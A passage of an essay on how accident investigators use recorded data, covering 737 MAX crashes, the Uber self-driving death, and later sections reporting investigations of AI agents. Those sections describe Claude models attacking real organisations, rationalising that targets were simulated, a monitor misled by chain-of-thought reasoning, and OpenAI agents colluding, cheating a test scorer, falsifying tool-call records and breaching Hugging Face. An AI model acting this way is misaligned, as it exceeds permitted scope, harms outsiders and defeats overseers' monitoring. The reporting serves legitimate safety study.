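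Xtra had little to gain by cooperating. The FAA revoked its repair certificate on the day KNKT published its report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). But the NTSB can subpoena records, and a US repair station must keep its records for two years and let the FAA inspect it. Xtra's records were 13 months old when the team visited. If the sensor had spent another year in storage, the company could legally have thrown the records away.

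Collins had a better reason to help, because the calibration test pointed to a mistake during the repair rather than a defect in its product. It supplied the new sensor for the demonstration and repeated the test at its own plant in February 2019. Boeing took part through the NTSB's party system, and after regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, it needed their approval to get the aircraft flying again. According to NTSB testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the agency's investigators had access to all the investigative data, including the recorders, simulator sessions and certification analysis.

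Even with that cooperation, some evidence arrived late. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. Boeing gave the messages to US prosecutors early in 2019, but the FAA did not receive them until October, about a week before the Indonesian report came out. In 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year. A company facing prosecution has reasons to withhold documents, even from investigators who do not assign blame.

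### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. Just after lift-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never exceeded 15.3. MCAS commanded nose-down trim four times, but the stabiliser moved only three times, because the crew had used the cutout switches. They then found they could not trim the aircraft by hand. Electric trim was working again near the end, and the last MCAS command pushed the nose down.

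The investigators agreed that a false reading had triggered MCAS but disagreed about what had caused it. In its final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) blamed electrical faults that had existed since Boeing built the aircraft. It said these made the sensor's heater fail, which led to the false readings. The NTSB replied that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off. France's BEA also blamed a bird, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

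Both explanations have to account for a bad angle reading and a failed heater. A bird could cause both at once, because the heater warms the vane. The order of events in Ethiopia's own preliminary report also favours a bird. The two angle readings diverged about two seconds before an anti-ice caution, and the recorded heater status changed four seconds after that. This is not decisive because the FDR may have sampled the heater too rarely to show exactly when it failed. But the heater keeps ice off the vane, and losing it on a mild morning would not normally swing the vane by 60 degrees. The Ethiopian explanation therefore works only if the electrical fault also corrupted the angle signal.

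The agencies also had national interests at stake. The EAIB was investigating an accident to Ethiopia's state-owned airline, and the NTSB represented the country that had designed and certified the aircraft. The BEA's support for the bird strike explanation is somewhat stronger evidence, since France is home to Boeing's main rival, Airbus, and had no obvious reason to protect Boeing.

The agencies also disagreed about the crew. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the BEA and NTSB accused the EAIB of ignoring or suppressing information from both recorders. The FDR showed, for example, that the engines stayed at take-off thrust. At the resulting speed, air pressure on the tail made the manual trim wheel very hard to turn. This helps explain why the crew could not recover, but it does not reduce MCAS's role in causing the emergency.

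Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, called the Ethiopian report "deeply flawed" but accepted Boeing's responsibility, according to AviationPros. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on the flight, was distressed that the agencies were disputing the report.

Annex 13 lets participating countries comment on a draft report. If the lead country does not accept their comments, it should append them on request. According to AirInsight, the final Ethiopian report differed significantly from the draft, and the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its comments on its own website. In January 2023 the NTSB published more comments and complained that the EAIB's report left out the NTSB's evidence for a bird strike.

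## The 2018 Uber test car death: a machine whose internal state was recorded

The NTSB also investigates some road accidents, and one in 2018 involved an automated system much more complicated than MCAS. On 18 March a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and software, and employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat and take over in an emergency.

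The software had logged what it detected, how it classified each object, where it predicted the object would go and what it planned to do. An input-output log would have left out all of this internal state.

Uber gave investigators data on the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of the sensor readings. The Volvo's electronics had separately recorded the seconds around the impact, and the two records of the car's motion matched. But the Volvo did not record the classifications and predictions made by Uber's system, so investigators relied on Uber for those.

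### The last six seconds

The car was going about 44 mph in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was crossing from the median to the car's left, away from any crosswalk. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar measures distance with laser light, and "other" means an unidentified object.

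| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, 350 feet away |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | |
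| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; braking delay begins |
| About 1 | | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; system plans to slow gradually |
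| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber had limited both the system's braking, to 7 metres per second squared (about three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road), and how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system withheld braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to take over, but it did not alert the operator when the second began. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe.

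By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph even if it had braked immediately within Uber's limits. The delay therefore probably mattered less than the errors in the four seconds before it.

### Why losing the track mattered

The system predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, and from a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its tracking history. An object newly classed as "other" had neither a history nor a goal, so the system predicted that it would stay where it was.

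Herzberg's earlier positions would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane. She was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 3.9 seconds before, she was just entering the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the median, judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's report. Her pace was therefore a little under 6 feet per second. The car's lane began nearly 14 feet further on, so at that pace she would reach it about 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is when the log first records her as partly in it.

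A simple projection could therefore have predicted the conflict almost four seconds ahead, when the car was 243 feet away. Even within Uber's braking limits, the car could have stopped in about 140 feet.

The system also predicted Herzberg's path wrongly when it had a short history to use. Its classification of her stayed the same between 4.2 and 3.9 seconds before impact, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It evidently gave more weight to how a vehicle is expected to behave than to a fraction of a second of movement. Even if it had recognised her as a pedestrian, it had no goal to assign to someone crossing away from a crosswalk, though it might have predicted her path from her speed if the classification had lasted.

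Uber later changed the software to keep the history and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that the new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself. The new version also contained several changes, so the result does not show how much difference keeping the history would have made on its own.

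### If only the inputs and outputs had survived

If the car had stored only its forward video and a record of its steering and braking, investigators would probably have suspected that the system failed to detect Herzberg in the dark. In the video, she becomes visible about two seconds before the impact, starting with her shoes.

The car slowed from about 45 mph to 39 before it hit the pedestrian because the system had planned to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. From the braking record alone, investigators could have mistaken this for a weak, late response to a person in the road.

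| Explanation that would have remained open | Logged variable that closed it |
|---|---|
| The sensors did not detect her | Radar detection at 5.6 seconds, lidar at 5.2 |
| A sensor or computer failed | Fault status: no failures reported, and detections continued |
| The system recognised a pedestrian but expected her to wait | Classification: never "pedestrian" |
| It predicted that she would cross, but expected to miss her | Predicted path: stationary or along the next lane until 1.2 seconds before impact |
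| It slowed down because of her | Motion plan: slow for a right turn |
| It commanded hard braking, but the brakes failed | Braking state: withheld for one second, then a gradual slowdown |
| The operator had already switched it off | Engagement status: on until 0.02 seconds before impact |

Investigators could test some of these explanations in other ways. For example, they inspected the brakes and found no defect. But no inspection of the car could have revealed that the system had classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unidentified object, and then as a vehicle again.

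An outside expert tried to work out the sequence of events in 4brad's *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, a blog post apparently written before the full timeline was public. The expert guessed correctly that the system had classified Herzberg as both an unknown object and a vehicle, but noted that it was unknown when the classification had changed and whether the system had matched its radar and lidar detections to the same object.

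The NTSB's first account was also incomplete. According to the trade site Just Auto, the preliminary findings said the system classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, which could suggest that it was gradually identifying her. The final timeline is more damaging because it shows that the classification kept switching back and the system kept discarding the evidence of movement.

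Uber's engineers had named and defined these variables, which made them much easier to interpret than a neural network's activations. Still, the log recorded that the system classified Herzberg as a vehicle, but not what about her shape or movement led it to do so. The NTSB's report attributes the failure to recognise her partly to the lack of a crosswalk, but also states that the system could classify pedestrians away from crosswalks. The lack of a crosswalk therefore better explains why the system predicted her path wrongly than why it misclassified her.

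When the system newly classified Herzberg as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would stay still, but when it made the same classification again at 1.2 seconds, it assigned her a goal. The NTSB did not explain the difference, noting only that the predictions depended on numerous factors beyond those in its timeline.

### Why Uber had chosen these rules

The log showed investigators which rules the system had followed, but they had to ask Uber why those rules existed. Uber said it had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but objected to combining it with a rule against braking when it would only make a crash less severe. The NTSB gave no comparable explanation for why Uber had discarded the tracking history.

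Interviews and training records showed that Uber knew pedestrians crossed mid-block, which made its software's lack of a goal for them harder to excuse. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this on a closed course, using motorised dummies, and relied on them to handle the hazard.

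The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The log could show that they were off, but Volvo and Uber had to explain why. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no set priority between conflicting commands from the two systems. By December 2018 Uber had fixed both problems by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo to prioritize the braking commands.

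Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

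### The operator and her supervisors

The operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her report problems, and that she had put her personal phone in her purse. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Video from inside the car showed her placing a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip, and records that police obtained from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

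No camera recorded the phone's screen, so the streaming records alone could not prove that she was watching, but the direction of her gaze makes it very likely. She looked down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

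The NTSB used interviews and company documents to find out why nobody had stopped this behaviour earlier. Uber originally put two people in each car, but in autumn 2017 it switched to one, which let it run more cars. Supervisors could watch video of the operators but rarely did, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018, so it knew about the problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

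As in its air investigations, the NTSB relied on parties with an interest in the outcome. NTSB documents list Noah Zych, Uber's head of system safety, as a member of the group that examined the company's operations. He also belonged to the group that examined the software.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to counter complacency as contributing factors. Green's *Death By Uber 4* calls the choice of probable cause inexplicable, since the NTSB had itself described how people inevitably lose vigilance when supervising a machine that almost always works. The objection is good, but ordinary loss of vigilance does not fully account for someone streaming a television show at work. More sensor data would not settle the dispute, because it is about which failure deserves the most emphasis.

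### Key Largo: who had the data?

The Tempe log was useful only because Uber gave it to investigators. US law bars the use of the investigating agency's reports in civil claims for damages. A company defending a lawsuit has more reason to be guarded about its data.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped. His car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

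In the lawsuit that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides disputed whether Tesla had key data from the crash. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that, when shown the evidence, Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the data was there. That may be true, since large companies can lose track of records, but a company that had concealed the data could say the same thing. Outsiders would need access to the company's systems to tell the difference.

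In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In July the Chamber filed a brief supporting Tesla, challenging the size of the punitive damages and the idea that carmakers must adopt non-standard safety features.

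## Anthropic's and the UK institute's investigations of Claude: testing what a transcript seems to say

Uber's log stored states that its engineers had named in advance, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle". An AI agent's chain of thought is in ordinary English, which makes it look easier to interpret. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relied on Claude's chain of thought to explain why the model had attacked real organisations, but withdrew the explanation less than six weeks later.

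The attacks happened during security tests in which an agent had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four incidents, Claude models got into outside organisations' systems.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents and described them as closer to operational failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was that Claude regularly called the internet simulated in its chain of thought. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

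It now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Isolating the tests properly would fix most of the problem if Claude was honestly mistaken, but if Claude interprets evidence to suit its task, it may do the same in places where nobody can isolate it.

### Reading the chain of thought

The investigators were most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, whose run lasted 1,881 actions. They began by reading the reasoning that preceded each action. At action 81, the model wrote that the checks on a registration page smelled "like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading its malicious software package to the real site would be unacceptable, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, it treated them as scripted actors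 in the exercise.

These passages could come from an honest mistake or a convenient one. Anthropic also notes that a model's chain of thought does not always include all of its reasoning. The chain of thought therefore recorded what the model wrote about the internet but was weak evidence of why it carried on.

The nearest counterpart to a chain of thought in aviation is the cockpit voice recording. What pilots say can also be incomplete or untrue, but it is mostly a by-product of flying, whereas a chain of thought becomes part of the input from which the model produces its next action. Anthropic demonstrated this with an unreleased research model from one of the other incidents. The model backed off in every run when investigators inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in no run when the statement was that the internet was simulated. A chain of thought can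 therefore help to cause an action even if it describes the evidence poorly.

A model's reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic ran an automated monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. With the research model, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. A careful investigator would therefore review a transcript both with and without the reasoning.

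### Showing the evidence to a fresh copy

The investigators tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the preceding context. They asked each copy whether the result was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 percent of the results as evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly identified only three results, or about 1 percent, as such evidence.

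The comparison is not entirely fair, because the investigators asked the copies a question that the original model had no need to raise. The original model did not address that question in its reasoning for 27 percent of the results. But it described another 72 percent as part of the simulation, so when it did take a side, it chose "real" only about once in seventy times.

The copies also had not read the false instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction gave the original model good reason to suspect a simulation at first, so some of the gap is not bias. But it was a much weaker reason to keep interpreting nearly everything the same way for another 1,800 actions.

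The research model showed a smaller gap. Separate copies judged 66 percent of its evidence to be signs of the real internet, while the model itself had judged 31 percent that way in its original reasoning. These figures cover only a period when the model was testing whether the internet was real, so they are not directly comparable with the other model's.

The missing alarms were a flaw in Boeing's simulator tests for MCAS, but Anthropic removed the context deliberately, to measure its effect. Anthropic also tested copies of the same model, an advantage no aviation investigator has, because a test pilot is a different person from the accident pilot.

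### Questioning a new run

The investigators also cut the transcript at chosen points, added a question from a human, and recorded the model's answer. They asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. When the cut came shortly after it had decided to upload the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero by around action 1,400, when it published the package.

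The figure jumped back to about 40 percent after a compaction, in which the system replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. This suggests that the model's answers depended on what the summary kept as well as on what the model had found out.

The model also admitted possible harm more often when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. It did so in 27 percent of answers, up from 13 percent. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with humans. That is possible, but the word "private" may also imply that there is something to confess. The effect was modest, and rewording other questions changed the answers too.

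When asked to justify themselves, the models contradicted their earlier statements. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated in 56 percent of cases, and it stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 percent. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, said 75 percent of the time that it had authorisation. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not, though the leading question may explain some of these concessions.

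In this method, the model that answers is a new run of Claude with only the transcript to go on, so it cannot supply a missing fact about the original run. A human witness sometimes can, as when the Eastwind captain could tell investigators which pedal he had pressed, which no recorder had stored. The new run's answers can show how the model tends to respond when given that transcript.

Investigators can ask Claude the same question hundreds of times from exactly the same point, change one word, and be sure that no earlier answer has influenced the next. They can't do this with people, who remember what an interviewer has already asked them.

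### Changing the transcript and running it again

In resampling, investigators run a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often after altering the text, to see whether its behaviour changes. This was the most useful method for choosing between the explanations, because each implies a different result. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it less likely to attack.

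The investigators edited a tool result to include signs of a real system just as the model was about to commit to the upload. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. But it still went ahead in about 45 percent of runs, roughly the same as without the edit. In one run it wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

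| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system added | Went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next action | Stopped in 90 percent of runs |
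| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40 percent of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Engaged the target in 67 percent of runs, compared with 69 percent before |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | Engaged it in 23 percent of runs, nearly always only to read data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never engaged it |

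The results count against July's explanation but do not rule it out. A model that writes that a target might be real has not concluded that it is, and an outright statement that the target was real did stop the original plan. Mythos 5 seems to have needed near certainty before it would change course, which is a poor standard for an agent that could harm strangers.

The incidents also had different causes, although the transcripts look similar and investigators who read only those might have grouped the two cases together. Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was real, so more evidence of that made no difference. It was mistaken about whether it had permission, which it had barely considered.

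Resampling also changed the assessment of the research model, which had stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When the investigators ran the model again from that point for up to ten actions at a time, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of runs, so the original outcome may have been luck rather than good judgement. Anthropic points out that a small chance of stopping could still add up. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance, the probability of the model stopping within 200 actions would be about 68 percent (1 − 0.945²⁰). But if a run that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, it might never stop. The company did not know which was more likely.

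The aviation counterpart is simulation. For USAir 427, the NTSB's engineers relied on a mathematical model of the aircraft. Anthropic could run the system that had failed as many times as it liked, but had to simulate its surroundings. In the longer runs, another Claude model made up the tool results, and replaying an agent exactly is difficult even with the original text. The edited transcripts still contained the harmful actions the model had already taken, which may have encouraged it to continue.

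These experiments gave the investigators only rates, so they could establish that a certain change made Mythos 5 stop more often, but not which influence was decisive in the run that did the damage. Even so, it is surprising that Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most among its methods. Its reason is that researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but both depend on what the model reports about itself, which was what was in doubt. Resampling does not depend on those reports.

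### Reading activations

Researchers use interpretability tools to try to work out what a neural network is computing from its activations, the internal numbers it calculates while processing text. The investigators used two of these tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a set of activations into a paragraph of English. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

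Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly referred to the environment as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these, or 19 percent, the NLA's descriptions contained signs that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. For example, the NLA described a real payment page at an online checkout that was called simulated in the reasoning. The T-lens found signals of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar control sentences.

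This is suggestive, but the checkout page was real, so the NLA may have picked up the page's contents instead of a judgement that the model kept to itself. The follow-up answers raise a similar problem. The NLA produced stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers that called the environment simulated and the actions harmless. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, and the NLA may have been describing that argument. Anthropic concedes this and treats the results as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

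Analysts can use an aircraft's documents to decode the numbers from its flight data recorder, but nobody has such a document for activations. An NLA is a trained system, and it can produce a fluent description that has no basis in the activations. A law requiring AI companies to keep activations would therefore preserve evidence that investigators can't yet interpret with much confidence.

### Searching the training records

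Indonesian investigators traced Lion Air's faulty sensor to a repair in Florida. Anthropic similarly searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning. Much of the search concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that score well.

Classifiers flagged mild biased reasoning in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 percent at the end. The most common kind, about two fifths of the flagged cases, was arguing that the tests would not check for a violation. In about 0.025 percent of episodes, the model behaved recklessly or dishonestly and reasoned that this was acceptable because it was in a simulation. It was in a simulation in those cases, but the behaviour was still unacceptable.

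The measured rate of biased reasoning did not rise over training, which is reasonable evidence against the simplest explanation, that training steadily rewarded it. However, the classifiers could only count bias that was visible in the transcripts. Anthropic found no single root cause.

Anthropic called it a mistake to have left certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training, and said this probably contributed to the problem. The tasks were impossible to complete legitimately, and the model was rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version with these tasks and one without. It released the one without because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Later, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. The average severity of biased reasoning, on a scale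 from 1 to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Like the workshop demonstration in Florida, this experiment showed that a suspected cause could have the suspected effect. It did not test the original decision exactly, because the later set of tasks was larger and more varied than the one the company had left out. More basically, the sensor had one wrong setting that investigators could reproduce and measure, while a model's tendencies come from the combined effect of a huge number of training episodes, perhaps none of them faulty.

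### The incident that the first search missed

For its July report, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for an upcoming inquiry by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

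An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the test, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration. It tried seven more times. This suggests that another contributing cause was a task the agent could neither finish nor leave. When investigators gave the research model an approved way to end a broken task, the model used it in every run, within four turns of losing its target.

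Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The AAIB started from a known failure and used measured quantities to compare British Airways 38 with other flights, whereas Anthropic was searching text for unknown failures. Finding the four incidents again is a useful check, but investigators already knew what those looked like. If the reviewing model also read the chain of thought, it might have let through a persuasive argument that everything was simulated, as the monitor did.

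### The UK institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had its own incident in late July, during a security test in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

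The institute was more cautious in its first report than Anthropic had been, stating that it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people (quoted in Willison, 2026). In October the institute published an attempt to find out, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers started from the compaction summary the model was relying on just before it submitted the code. The summary called the maintainer a "persona", which they replaced with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the tool results. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real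 person and whether it was within the test's scope.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs (12 percent). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 percent.

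This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an outright statement stopped the upload. The incidents differed, but where the statement appears may also matter. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while the institute's clarifications were in a long summary that also contained the plan of attack. Anthropic's own reminders of the permitted targets lost much of their effect within three turns.

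Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Human programmers often use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they found favoured a simulation, which they called motivated reasoning. The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be invalid than arguments for a true one. More significantly, Mythos 5 used such invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did.

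The summary resembles an aircraft's maintenance log. The log that Lion Air 610's crew received left out the stall warning, and the summary passed on the word "persona" as though it were a fact. A pilot can doubt a log entry because somebody else wrote it, but the summary may be almost the only record an agent has of its earlier work.

### What the replay could not settle

The researchers had changed the original wording, so they could not establish what had decided the outcome in July. They also relied heavily on chain of thought and on answers from the models they were investigating, and acknowledged that it was unclear how to verify either. They suspected that training had favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but did not know enough about the training to test this.

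The investigators also couldn't be sure that newer models had improved. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent. But the newer Claude models suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. Boeing's and the NTSB's test pilots also knew what was coming, but the investigators in those cases were aware of it.

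The replay also revealed a problem with chain-of-thought summaries, which a separate model writes. In the institute's experiments, between 15 and 45 percent of transcripts with summarised reasoning contained a refusal to continue the task, and so did the original incident's transcript. Järviniemi and colleagues think the refusals came from the summarising model. An investigator with only the summary might have concluded that the agent had objected to the attack and then gone ahead anyway. The BEA made a similar mistake when it misunderstood one of Air France 447's maintenance messages, but it could check its interpretation against the flight data recorder. Checking the summary required the full chain of thought.

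### Who investigated whom

Anthropic had a stake in the result of its own investigation. It chose the questions, designed the classifiers and decided what to publish. An aircraft manufacturer has much less control over an NTSB investigation. Language models graded most of the outputs, and employees could not check them all by hand.

The assessment is, however, more critical of Anthropic than the July report was. In it, Anthropic shifted much of the blame from a misconfigured test to its own model and admitted a training mistake. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. These are reasons to take the findings seriously, especially the unflattering ones. The more reassuring claims, such as that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, deserve more caution.

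The institute's results agree with Anthropic's on the main points, but the two investigations were not fully independent. The teams shared findings as they worked, and the institute used Anthropic's Opus 5 to classify the results. The institute also had a reason to emphasise the model's failings, since it had switched on the internet access and had no dedicated monitoring. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a simpler account: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That explains why the agents attacked something, but not why they attacked people outside the exercise. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports the institute's finding that this sometimes happened even when the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

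METR is the first real outsider to investigate the incidents. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for it to investigate all four, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial eight-week term would have ended in about early November, but the two sides can extend it. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that they were also sharing their transcripts with METR for an independent review. Neither the September assessment nor the October replay could draw on METR's conclusions.

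The University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, an academic commentary on the company's response, demands independent scrutiny of how AI companies train their models. Anthropic described METR's access as wide-ranging but did not mention training records, which the UK institute lacked when it tried to explain why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did.

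## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: working from incomplete and partly false logs

The investigators of the Claude incidents had reason to doubt the models' reasoning, but little reason to doubt that the recorded tool calls had happened. In another incident that July, at OpenAI, agents had falsified some of the tool call records.

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found they could leave messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They used it to work on ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. Some got onto the internet and found exposed login credentials, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts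 AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

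### Six days at OpenAI

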